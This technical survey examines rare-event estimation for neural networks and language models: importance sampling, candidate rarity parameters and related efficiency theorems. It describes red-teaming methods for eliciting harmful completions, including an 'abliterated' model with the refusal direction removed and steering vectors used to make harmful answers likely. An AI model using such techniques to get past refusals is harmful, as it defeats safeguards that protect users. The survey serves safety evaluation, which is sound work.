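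The number of dominating points, $r$, enters the bound as a constant factor. It does not affect the limit, but a network with a million dominating points would have a bound a million times larger than a network with one.

The theorem extends to inputs from a mixture of Gaussians. It also assumes that $\Pr(g(X) \ge \gamma) > 0$ for every $\gamma$, which Bai and colleagues describe as very general. This assumption excludes any model whose output has a maximum, including random forests, one of the two model types in their title. A random forest averages values stored at the ends of its decision trees, and it has finitely many of these values, so its output cannot exceed the largest. One can still run the search and the sampler on a random forest, but no limit in $\gamma$ exists for it.

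### What the experiments varied

Bai and colleagues never raise the threshold in their experiments. They fix it and shrink the variance $\sigma^2$ of the Gaussian input instead.

Their first test trains a network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs to approximate a formula on the square $[0,5]^2$, with the threshold at 500. The search finds one dominating point, at about $(3.37, 2.61)$. With 50,000 samples per problem, the relative error rises from about 2.5 to 10 as the event becomes rarer, compared with 5 to 55 for a proposal that samples the square uniformly. In a second test, the event consists of two separate regions, and the search finds one dominating point in each. The uniform proposal's relative error rises from two to five or six times that of the mixture. The threshold in the first test cannot be raised indefinitely, because the formula peaks at about 541 on the square and the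 event excludes points outside it.

A more realistic test uses data from a gamma-ray telescope, with ten features per image and two classes. The network has two hidden layers with 20 neurons and classifies 87% of the test images correctly. Bai and colleagues take one correctly classified image, add Gaussian noise to its features and estimate the probability that the classification changes. They find 217 dominating points for the network and 53 for a random forest trained on the same data. For $\sigma^2$ between 0.03 and 0.1, 50,000 samples give tight confidence intervals.

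The tight intervals that they take as a sign of accuracy are weak evidence by themselves, because a proposal that missed a whole region would usually produce tight intervals too. The search is better evidence, because it stops only when no part of the event is left uncovered. The experiments therefore support the sampler as a practical method for small networks, but they do not test the theorem directly, because they hold fixed the parameter that goes to infinity in the theorem.

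### Learning the proposal from less rare samples

Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers*, keep the output threshold as the rarity parameter but drop the search. They consider solving such programs impractical for a deep network and want a method that only needs to evaluate $g$.

Deo and Murthy start from the ideal proposal, which is the input distribution restricted to the event. They show that, after rescaling, the ideal proposals for a high threshold $\gamma$ and a much lower level $l$ concentrate on the same regions, a property they call self-similarity. For example, if large outputs at level $l$ come mostly from two inputs being large together, the same is true at level $\gamma$, but with larger inputs. Samples that reach $l$ are easy to get, and they show where to look for samples that reach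 $\gamma$.

The method draws ordinary samples from the input distribution and stretches them. Coordinate $i$ of a sample $x$ becomes

$$T_i(x) = x_i\left(\frac{\gamma}{l}\right)^{\kappa_i(x)}, \qquad \kappa_i(x) = \frac{\log(1+|x_i|)}{\rho\,\max_j \log(1+|x_j|)},$$

where $\rho$ describes how fast $g$ grows far from the origin ($\rho = 1$ for a ReLU network). The largest coordinate gets the full stretch and smaller ones get less, so a sample with one dominant coordinate keeps it. The estimator then weights each stretched sample that lands in the event by the likelihood ratio, which requires only the input density and the derivative of $T$. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023), a later tutorial, presents the aim as a single transformation that serves a large class of problems without tailoring to each one.

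In one dimension, with $g(x) = x$ and a standard normal input, the formula reduces to multiplying every sample by $\gamma/l$. The proposal is therefore $N(0, (\gamma/l)^2)$, a wide normal distribution still centred on zero. Its relative variance can be worked out exactly. Here are the values for $l = 1$ beside those of the shifted normal:

| $\gamma$ | Relative variance, $N(\gamma,1)$ | Relative variance, $N(0,\gamma^2)$ |
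|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 55 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 77 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 210 |

The wide proposal needs 10 to 18 times as many draws, a modest increase for a method that doesn't require knowing where the event is. For large $\gamma$ its relative variance is close to $1.25\,\gamma^2 e^{l^2/2}/l$, so it is logarithmically efficient for any fixed $l$. If $l$ were always half of $\gamma$, the factor $e^{l^2/2}$ would become $e^{\gamma^2/8}$ and the proposal would no longer be logarithmically efficient. The general theorem therefore requires $l$ to grow more slowly than any power of $\gamma$.

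That theorem covers far more input distributions than the Gaussian, including exponential and Weibull variables and many kinds of dependence. A second theorem adds heavier tails such as the log-normal and Pareto. The function $g$ must keep growing. For some $\rho > 0$, $g(nx)/n^\rho$ must converge as $n$ grows, and the limit must be positive for at least some directions $x$. The event must also lie where all coordinates are positive once $\gamma$ is large. A ReLU network can meet the growth condition because, far from the origin, it behaves like the same network with its constant terms removed.

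In one experiment, Deo and Murthy estimate the chance of a very costly trip across a $5\times5$ grid of roads whose costs depend on five random factors. For probabilities between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$, with 1,000 samples each, a log-log plot of variance against probability is close to a straight line with slope 2, compared with slope 1 for naive sampling. At a probability of about $10^{-6}$, their method removes more than 99.99% of the naive variance for any $l$ between 200 and 450, so $l$ does not need fine tuning.

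A second experiment uses a pool of 3,000 loans whose default risk depends on five common factors through a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The probabilities range from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-9}$, and the log-variance is between 1.6 and 2 times that of naive sampling. This range is wide in practice, since at $q = 10^{-9}$ the relative variance is 1 if the variance is $q^2$ and about 4,000 if it is $q^{1.6}$.

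To get a family of problems from the loan problem, Deo and Murthy "embed the given problem in the sequence of estimation problems" indexed by the number of loans. In their theorem, each loan becomes safer at a matching rate as the pool grows. In their experiment, the pool stays at 3,000 loans and only the safety of the loans changes.

### The margin of a language model has a largest value

For a language model, the natural choice of $g$ is the margin, which is positive when the model outputs the target token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) already uses the margin as the score in a splitting method with increasing margin levels. So we might hope to raise the threshold on the margin and apply either theorem.

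This view fails because inputs of a fixed length form a finite set, so the margin has a maximum, $m^*$, and $\Pr(\text{margin} \ge \gamma)$ is zero for every $\gamma$ above it. Bai and colleagues' assumption of a positive probability at every $\gamma$ is therefore false, and the relative error is undefined above $m^*$.

Below $m^*$, the probability is at least that of the least likely possible input, because the event contains at least one possible string. Wu and Hilton tested distributions with lengths between 21 and 34 tokens. Suppose there are 33 positions, each filled independently from 100 equally likely tokens. Every string then has probability $100^{-33} = 10^{-66}$, so no event can have a positive probability below that. Token frequencies in real text are uneven, which makes this minimum smaller but still positive.

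Letting $\gamma$ approach $m^*$ from below again leads to a constant sequence of probabilities, on which neither criterion can rank estimators. Once $\gamma$ is close enough to $m^*$, the event consists only of the strings that attain the maximum, so its probability stops changing.

A probability of $10^{-66}$ is far below the smallest of Wu and Hilton's reference probabilities, which is $10^{-9}$. But treating $10^{-66}$ as zero would not by itself make the theorems apply. They describe an event that moves steadily outward through a continuous space, and an event made up of strings need not behave that way. Near the top of the output range, the event may be three strings with nothing in common, and a Gaussian tail gives no guidance on how to search for them.

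Bai and colleagues' search also requires a piecewise linear network, which Wu and Hilton's models are not. They use GELU, a smooth activation function. The mixed integer program allows normalisation layers only if their mean and scale are fixed, which makes the layers linear, but a language model normalises each activation vector by that vector's own size.

### Continuous activations have a bound too

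The finiteness of text would not matter if we worked with the model's internal activations, which are vectors of real numbers. Parulekar and Liu fit a continuous, heavy-tailed distribution to the activations just before the last normalisation layer and estimate the chance that a vector drawn from it has a positive margin. Probabilities under such a distribution have no floor like $10^{-66}$.

The margin still has an upper limit because of the normalisation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains that the last normalisation layer rescales every activation vector to the same length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere, and that the output matrix then turns the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. (A small constant that prevents division by zero in fact leaves the vectors slightly inside the sphere.) The model's logits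 lie on or inside this ellipse, so they are bounded. This applies to virtually all widely used language models.

The bound is easy to write down. Let the activation have $d$ coordinates, so that its normalised length is at most $\sqrt d$. Let $w_i$ be the vector that produces the logit of token $i$, with the layer's learned scaling included, and let $c_i$ be the constant part of that logit. The margin is the smallest of the differences between the logit of $t$ and those of the other tokens, so

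$$\text{margin} \le \min_{i\neq t}\left(\sqrt d\,\|w_t - w_i\| + c_t - c_i\right).$$

In Wu and Hilton's models, $d = 512$, so an activation's margin can't exceed $\sqrt d \approx 22.6$, however far the activation is from the origin before normalisation.

The same fact makes Deo and Murthy's growth condition fail. Doubling an activation vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, apart from the effect of that small constant. The margin therefore levels off along every direction, so $g(nx)/n^\rho$ tends to zero rather than to a positive limit for every positive $\rho$. Stretching samples outward can change the output only by changing their direction.

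With continuous activations, unlike with strings, letting $\gamma$ approach the largest possible margin gives a sequence of positive probabilities that tends to zero. But the event then narrows to a thin cone of directions instead of receding to infinity, and neither theorem covers that case.

Bai and colleagues' theorem would apply to Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation if we replaced the real activations with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. The method uses the activations after normalisation, where the margin is the smallest of 48,261 linear functions, one for each competing token. Then $g$ would be piecewise linear, the input would be Gaussian and, as long as some direction favours $t$ over every other token, the margin would have no maximum. The event is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex, so it has a single dominating point under a Gaussian. Wu and Hilton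 compute that point, which they call the shortest accepting vector, but they use it to choose a direction for splitting activations into two components, not as the centre of a proposal.

But the margin is unbounded there only because the Gaussian is not restricted to the sphere. At high thresholds, the Gaussian's tail probability comes entirely from vectors too long for the model to produce. The theorem would guarantee a small sampling error for that probability, which is positive, while the model's is zero. At lower thresholds, the two probabilities could still differ by orders of magnitude, and drawing more samples would not reduce the difference.

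The stretching method also has difficulty in high dimensions. In the normal example, suppose we add coordinates that have no effect on the event and multiply every coordinate by 5. Each extra coordinate multiplies the second moment by about 3.6, so 511 of them multiply it by about $10^{282}$. Deo and Murthy's transformation is gentler because it stretches small coordinates less, but they stretched only five coordinates in each of the two experiments described above. For any fixed dimension, a factor of this kind is polynomial in $\gamma$, so it does not affect logarithmic efficiency.

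### The event of interest is at zero

Even if the margin had no maximum, we would still want the probability only at a threshold of zero. A margin above 10 is a different and rarer event, in which the model outputs $t$ and no other token comes close. The definitions constrain only the limit as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, so they don't constrain what happens at $\gamma = 0$.

Classifiers in general have this problem. In the telescope experiment, the classification changes when one class's score overtakes the other's, so the threshold on the difference is also zero. That may be why Bai and colleagues varied the noise. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) develops its theory for a fixed threshold, with the strength of the noise tending to zero. It assumes a smooth function of Gaussian noise and a single, well-behaved most likely point on the boundary of the event. Smoothness suits GELU better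 than piecewise linearity does, but the theory's rarity parameter is the strength of the noise rather than the threshold.

For a rare target token, the useful margin levels are negative. On a typical input the margin is well below zero, say $-20$. The events "margin at least $-15$", "at least $-10$" and so on become steadily rarer up to the target event, "margin at least $0$", and naive sampling can produce examples of the more common ones. Deo and Murthy's idea of learning from less rare samples could therefore still be useful, but their formula has no direct counterpart here because it depends on the ratio $\gamma/l$, which is zero when $\gamma = 0$. If we measure from the typical margin instead, the levels $-10$ and $0$ become 10 and 20, with a ratio of 2. If we measure from $-30$, they become 20 and 30, with a ratio of 1.5. The choice of origin stops mattering as $\gamma$ goes to infinity,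 but at a single fixed threshold it changes the proposal.

The target token's rank among all the logits can replace the margin as the score. The events are then "in the top 1,000", "in the top 100", "in the top 10" and finally "first", which is the same event as a positive margin. An input where $t$ is second by a wide gap is one place from this event by rank but far from it by margin. So a language model doesn't determine a single family of events either, even though the threshold is a more natural parameter than most.

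For a fixed model, distribution and token, we can measure how an estimator's error grows by running it at several margin levels below zero and plotting its variance against the probability, as Deo and Murthy did. A slope near 2 on logarithmic axes over three or four orders of magnitude is evidence about that estimator on that model. It distinguishes the estimator from naive sampling, which no asymptotic criterion could do from a single probability.

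However, the slope is an average over the measured levels and can't be treated as a limit. In the one-sided normal example, the relative variance of the shifted proposal rises from 3.4 at $\gamma = 3$ to 5.7 at $\gamma = 5$, while the probability $q$ falls by a factor of 4,700, so the relative variance grows like $q^{-0.06}$. Extending this trend to $\gamma = 10$ predicts a relative variance of about 58, five times the true value of 11.7. The extrapolation errs on the safe side here because the relative variance grows only linearly in $\gamma$. For a language model, we have no theorem describing how the relative variance changes as the probability falls from the last level we can check toward zero.

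## Noise, temperature, length, width and other candidate parameters

Besides raising a threshold, one can make an event rarer by shrinking the noise on an input, lowering the temperature at which a model samples, changing the length of its answers or widening the network. To serve as $\gamma$ for one model and one target token, a parameter must leave the model unchanged, send the probability to zero, and give the original problem at some value. Someone must also prove that an estimator stays efficient as the probability goes to zero. None of the candidates below clearly meets all these conditions for a target token, though noise meets them for some image classifiers.

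### Noise around one input

Take an image $x_0$ that a network classifies correctly and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Let $q(\sigma)$ be the probability that the network gets the noisy image wrong, and let $r$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest point that it gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong is flat, only the part of the noise at right angles to it matters, so

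$$q(\sigma) = \Pr(Z > r/\sigma) \approx \frac{\sigma}{r\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. This is the one-sided normal example again, with $\gamma = r/\sigma$. A curved boundary changes the factor in front but not the exponent, as long as the failure region has some volume next to its nearest point.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) checks this formula against real image classifiers. For each test image, it compares an estimate of $r$ with the noise level at which the classifier errs 1% of the time. In a linear model, $r$ is 2.33 times that noise level, and the networks came close to this ratio. If the formula also holds at lower noise levels, a classifier that errs 1% of the time at noise level $\sigma$ errs with probability $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\sigma/2$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$ at $\sigma/3$.

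An efficiency result for piecewise linear networks follows from the likelihood-ratio bound for dominating points. In standardised coordinates, shrinking $\sigma$ moves all the dominating points outward by the same factor and leaves their number, $m$, unchanged. One search therefore serves the whole family, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb E[Y^2] \le m\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\,q(\sigma).$$

Since $\log q(\sigma)$ is close to $-r^2/2\sigma^2$ for small $\sigma$, the right-hand side shrinks like $q^2$ on a logarithmic scale. The mixture proposal is thus logarithmically efficient as $\sigma \to 0$. The network stays fixed as $\sigma$ varies, and measuring its robustness at a particular $\sigma$ is one of the problems in the family indexed by $\sigma$.

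Text is different because tokens are discrete. One could add noise to each token's embedding, the vector of real numbers that represents it inside the model. But the noisy vector would almost never be the embedding of any token, so $q(\sigma)$ would describe inputs that no text can produce.

Random editing is the nearest equivalent for text. It starts from a string that doesn't trigger $t$ and replaces each token, independently with probability $\varepsilon$, with a fresh draw from that position's distribution under $D$. As $\varepsilon \to 0$, the probability of triggering $t$ falls like $\varepsilon^k$, where $k$ is the smallest number of replacements that can trigger $t$. If $D$ draws its tokens independently, $\varepsilon = 1$ gives back $D$, so the problem of interest is at the opposite end of the range from the limit.

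Bounded relative error is easy to obtain in this family and may be of little practical use. Suppose there are 33 positions with 100 equally likely tokens each, and the model outputs $t$ exactly when two particular positions hold two particular tokens, neither of which is in place at the start. Then $q(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^2/10^4$. A proposal that always edits at a rate of $2/33$ has bounded relative error, because its relative variance tends to a constant as $\varepsilon \to 0$. But that constant is about $1.9 \times 10^7$, so 10% accuracy takes 1.9 billion draws. Naive sampling takes a million draws to reach the same accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$, the problem of interest.

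### Softmax temperature

Wu and Hilton's models always output the top token, but deployed models usually sample each token at random. Token $i$ then has probability

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{M_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{M_j(x)/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Low temperatures favour the top token more strongly.

For a fixed prompt, if token $t$ trails the top token by $\Delta$ logits, its probability at temperature $T$ is at most $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which goes to zero as $T$ does. For $\Delta = 10$, the bound is $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ at $T = 1$, $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ at $T = 0.5$ and $4.2 \times 10^{-18}$ at $T = 0.25$. The weights stay fixed as $T$ changes, and the range of temperatures includes the usual setting of $T = 1$. But a single token's probability does not have to be estimated, because one run of the model gives all the logits needed to compute it exactly.

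Events that concern a whole completion (the full sampled answer) do need estimation, because there are too many completions to sum over. At low temperature, the probability of one completion is roughly $e^{-c/T}$, where $c$ is the sum, over its tokens, of the logit gap between the chosen token and the top one. As $T \to 0$, the completion with the smallest $c$ accounts for nearly all of the event's probability, but it may contribute very little at $T = 1$. Suppose the event consists of one completion with $c = 20$ and a million completions with $c = 25$. If we leave out the normalising sums, the single completion contributes $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $T = 1$, and the million contribute $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$. The single completion contributes more than the million only below $T \approx 0.36$. A sampler that finds only that completion would look excellent in the limit but miss nearly all of the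 probability at the temperature people use.

Temperature is not a rarity parameter when the softmax probability of $t$ is averaged over random inputs. As $T \to 0$, this probability tends to 1 on the strings where $t$ has the top logit and to 0 on the rest, ties aside. Its average over $D$ therefore tends to $q$, which is positive, and the limit is the original problem with its original probability. As $T$ grows, the average moves from $q$ to about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, because all 48,262 tokens in Wu and Hilton's vocabulary become equally likely.

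### A path between two models

A less safe relative of the model can also supply a family. In a 2026 post on predicting rare failures with 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled answers), Pernice and Aranguri combine Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, with an "abliterated" version that lacks the internal direction behind refusals. They interpolate the two models' logits at every token, not their weights:

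$$M^{(\alpha)} = \alpha\,M^{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,M^{\text{abliterated}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the original model, which almost never complies with some harmful requests. At smaller $\alpha$ it complies more often, and a few rollouts are enough to measure the rate. The method has two stages:

1. Scan down from $\alpha = 0.95$ in steps of 0.05, with 10 rollouts at each step, until the model complies at least half the time.
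2. Go back up with 13 to 100 rollouts per step, stop at the first step with no compliance, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and read off its value at $\alpha = 1$.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on the 200 standard harmful requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark, keeping those that the original model refused 100 times out of 100. They measured how well each method separates requests with at least one compliance in 100,000 rollouts from requests with none. Their method did as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts, and it beat importance sampling with the abliterated model as proposal. The factor of 30 measures how well the method separates the requests, not how accurately it estimates their compliance rates.

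The method has two stated limits. It needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and the straight line is an empirical regularity that may not hold in other settings.

For one exact completion, a line fitted to the log-probability at smaller values of $\alpha$ overestimates it at $\alpha = 1$, which is the safer error. Interpolating logits makes each token's probability proportional to $p_{\text{original}}^{\alpha}\,p_{\text{abliterated}}^{1-\alpha}$. Its logarithm is therefore a linear function of $\alpha$ minus a convex one, the logarithm of the normalising sum, so the curve bends downward. Compliance, however, covers a huge number of completions, and the logarithm of their total probability can bend either way.

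The stopping rule also biases the estimate upward. At a step where the true rate is 0.2%, 100 rollouts usually contain no compliance, and the step is left out of the fit. If any rollout does comply, the recorded rate is at least 1%, or at least five times the true rate. More rollouts would reduce this bias but not any error from the shape of the curve.

The model changes along this interpolation path, which ends at the problem of interest. The probability there is small but positive, so the path has no rare-event limit to which an efficiency criterion could apply.

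### Completion length

Longer answers make some events more common and others rarer. If every token has a 0.1% chance of being a forbidden word, an answer of 100 tokens contains one with probability of about 10%, and an answer of 1,000 tokens with probability of about 63%. But the chance that an average over $L$ tokens stays far from its typical value often falls exponentially in $L$, just as the chance that a sum of $n$ normal variables exceeds $0.3n$ falls exponentially in $n$. Large-deviations theory deals with this second kind of event.

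Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, bring methods from that tradition to whole completions. They score each completion $y$ with a function $\phi$ and sample from a tilted distribution,

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}\,p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability for $y$ and a negative $\lambda$ favours high scores. They can't draw from $p_\lambda$ directly, so they keep revising one completion. Each step cuts it at a random place, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the two scores. They then pool the samples from many values of $\lambda$ and reweight them to recover the distribution of $\phi$ under the original model.

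Dorman and colleagues test TinyStories-8M, a model trained on simple children's stories, and one of their questions is how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about $4 \times 10^8$ generated tokens for each method, tilted sampling reached probabilities orders of magnitude below those that could be estimated from 4.2 million ordinary completions. Many of the "hardest" completions it found were a syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model gave a high probability. Estimates in the far tail are less certain, since some changed by nearly their own size when the number of steps was doubled. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these are likely of the right order of magnitude.

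Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, ran this sampler on events with known probabilities and got no hits on those rarer than about $10^{-5}$. They attribute this to its local revisions, which rarely find isolated groups of completions.

Every completion in Dorman and colleagues' experiments has 100 tokens, so length is not the parameter. The experiments vary $\lambda$, which is a setting of the sampler, like the mean of a shifted normal proposal. The probabilities being estimated don't depend on $\lambda$.

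A theorem for growing $L$ would have to control a product of likelihood ratios. Yang and colleagues point out that the importance weight of a completion contains one such ratio per token, so small mismatches between proposal and model accumulate. If the tokens were independent and each multiplied the weight's second moment by 1.05, ten tokens would multiply it by 1.6, 100 tokens by about 130, and 1,000 tokens by $1.5 \times 10^{21}$. The ideal proposal avoids this growth, but using it requires knowing, after every token, the probability that the event will still occur.

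### Savings on a fixed prompt

Much of the recent work on completions doesn't use a rarity parameter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model answers one fixed query harmfully. Their proposal distribution comes from the same model with a "steering vector" added to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They soften the steering by mixing in the original model's token probabilities or by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They choose the settings by a search on a tenth of the queries and use likelihood ratios to correct for the change.

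On 313 harmful queries and five models, their estimates generally agree with those from 10,000 naive samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They give the example of estimating a probability around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples.

This is a saving at one level of rarity, and it is compatible with very different limits. If a proposal always had a twentieth of the naive variance, its second moment would be about $q/20$, and the logarithmic ratio would tend to 1, the same as for naive sampling. With bounded relative error, the saving would grow in proportion to $1/q$. Encouragingly, Angell and colleagues find a wider gap between the two methods when the behaviour is rarer. But at $q = 10^{-4}$, a reference run of 10,000 samples contains only one harmful answer on average, and some of their estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

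Yang and colleagues test smaller probabilities for which reference values are still available. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model, trained to produce the event with a penalty for departing from the original. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ that depend on the presence of particular tokens, this reduced computation by a factor of more than 800 on average, including training. The factors of 10, 20 and 800 cannot be treated as points on one curve, because they come from different methods, models and events.

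The query can't serve as the parameter either, because its effect is too erratic. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each query 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one query, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B went from $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.28.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do prove a limit theorem, but the number of samples goes to infinity and the event stays put. Their method generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and sorts the unfinished answers into groups. It then copies answers in thinly populated groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. For a large number of parallel answers, the estimate is approximately normal with some variance $\sigma_{\text{WE}}^2$ per answer,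 and the gain over naive sampling is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\sigma_{\text{WE}}^2}.$$

For one event with a reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, the estimated gain ranged from 0.18 to 2.16 depending on the choice of groups. A gain below 1 means naive sampling was better.

They also made the event more common by lowering the cut-off on a toxicity score from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. When they reused samples from two proposal-based methods tuned to the rarer event, the estimates for the more common event were about 60% too low. So a proposal tuned at one parameter value can fail at another, even within a family that has an obvious parameter.

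### The number of queries

A company that deploys a model may care less about one query than about the worst of the next million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of queries $n$ as its scale. Each query $x$ has an elicitation probability $p(x)$, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that a fraction $1/n$ of all queries exceeds. This is roughly the largest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ queries.

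To forecast $Q(n)$ from a small test, they turn each elicitation probability into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that the scores have the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the standard distributions for maxima. For large $s$ this means

$$\log \Pr(\psi > s) \approx as + b,$$

with $a$ negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and solve for the $s$ at which the left-hand side equals $\log(1/n)$. In terms of $p$, each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries start at $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the top 0.01% should start at about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the top 0.001% at about 1.7%.

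Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. Forecasts of how often $p$ exceeds a stated level had an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal.

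Formally, $n$ is a rarity parameter, because the model stays fixed and a random query exceeds $Q(n)$ with probability $1/n$ by definition, which tends to zero. But increasing $n$ makes the event rarer by raising the level $Q(n)$, so $n$ is just another way to specify an output threshold. The probability that a deployment produces at least one failure, however, grows with $n$. If each query fails with probability $10^{-9}$, it reaches 63% after a billion queries.

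The target-token problem almost fits. If we take $p(x)$ to be the softmax probability of $t$, then $t$ certainly has the top logit whenever $p(x)$ exceeds one half, so the share of inputs above that level is a lower bound on $q$. (The bound is exact, ties aside, when there are only two options, and Jones and colleagues use it that way for two-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation.)

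The fit is also based on a limit theorem, but a different kind. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if suitably rescaled maxima converge to a nondegenerate distribution, that distribution is one of three types, including the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of model training and then check it against data. Even if they are right about the type, the theorem concerns the shape of the tail and does not bound the error of a line through ten points. They warn that those ten points depend on which queries happened to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to reach the tail.

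### Network width

Network width does have a theorem about estimation. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks) with $w$ units in every layer and independent random weights drawn from $N(0, 2/w)$. (Gabriel Wu, who co-wrote Hilton's earlier paper, is a different person.) The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over Gaussian inputs, given its weights.

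Their method never runs an input through the network. It tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means and second-order ones are covariances. All higher ones are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The method carries the cumulants up to some order $K$ from layer to layer:

1. Start with the cumulants of the Gaussian input.
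2. At each weight matrix, update them with the exact rule for linear maps.
3. At each activation function, expand the function in Hermite polynomials, a series suited to Gaussian variables, and compute approximate new cumulants from the old ones.
4. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the mean.

Cutting off the series in step 3 adds little error for pairs of different units, because their covariance is typically of order $1/\sqrt w$ and its higher powers are tiny. The covariance of a unit with itself doesn't shrink with width, so the method handles repeated units separately by expanding powers of the activation function. With this correction and a related one, the mean squared error falls like $1/w^K$. When Wu and colleagues removed both, the error stopped falling with width.

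The theorem holds the depth fixed, assumes polynomial activation functions and lets $w$ go to infinity. For a target error $\varepsilon$ that shrinks at least as fast as $1/w$ but no faster than some power of $1/w$, the method achieves a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $w/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $w^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling.

To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a step that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. With four hidden layers of width 256 and $K = 3$, the cumulant method took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Naive sampling with that many samples does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below $1/5{,}695$. The cumulant method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It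 beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

The theorem alone does not imply the good performance at $10^{-6}$, which is an experimental finding about random networks. The theorem bounds the absolute error, averaged over random weights, so a relative error of $\delta$ requires $\varepsilon = \delta q$. If the bound applied to the step function, the time would be of order $w/(\delta^2q^2)$, compared with $w^2/(\delta^2q)$ for naive sampling. Ignoring constants, this is faster only when $q$ is larger than $1/w$, or about 0.4% at width 256.

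The network changes along this family, and widening it with the step fixed at 3 doesn't send the probability to zero. Width is a rarity parameter in other theorems. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (2026) treats events whose probability decays exponentially with width, but that probability is over random draws of the weights. A trained model's weights are fixed, and $q$ is a probability over its inputs.

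For a single network, the remaining limit is $\varepsilon \to 0$ at fixed width. Wu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a method like theirs can match sampling in this limit, even for random weights. They call trained networks a key challenge and expect that handling them will require access to the course of training.

### The candidates side by side

The table adds two families for comparison: output thresholds, and the target tokens of one model ordered from common to rare.

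| Candidate | Model fixed? | Probability tends to zero? | Target-token problem on the path? | Efficiency result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output threshold $\gamma$ | Yes | Not for a language model, whose margin has a maximum | Yes, at $\gamma = 0$ | Logarithmic efficiency for some unbounded outputs |
| Noise $\sigma$ around one input | Yes | Yes, roughly like $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$ | No, because tokens are discrete | Logarithmic efficiency for piecewise linear networks |
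| Editing rate $\varepsilon$ around one string | Yes | Yes, like $\varepsilon^k$ | At $\varepsilon = 1$, if $D$ draws tokens independently | Bounded relative error, possibly with a huge constant |
| Temperature $T$, fixed prompt | Yes | Yes, if $t$ is not the top token | No, the input is not random | Unnecessary for one token, whose probability is exact |
| Temperature $T$, random inputs | Yes | No, it tends to $q$ | Yes, in the limit $T \to 0$ | The criteria don't apply |
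| Interpolation $\alpha$ between two models | No | No, it ends at a positive value | The fixed-prompt version is, at $\alpha = 1$ | None, since the straight line is empirical |
| Completion length $L$ | Yes | For some events; others become more common | No, it concerns whole completions | Would require control of a product of $L$ ratios |
| Number of queries $n$ | Yes | Yes, $1/n$ by definition | Nearly, through a lower bound on $q$ | A limit law for maxima, with no bound on forecast error |
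| Network width $w$ | No | Not with a fixed output step | No | Faster than sampling for average outputs of random networks |
| Target tokens, common to rare | Yes | No, the vocabulary is finite | Yes | The criteria don't apply |

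## The view that guarantees should be stated for a single problem

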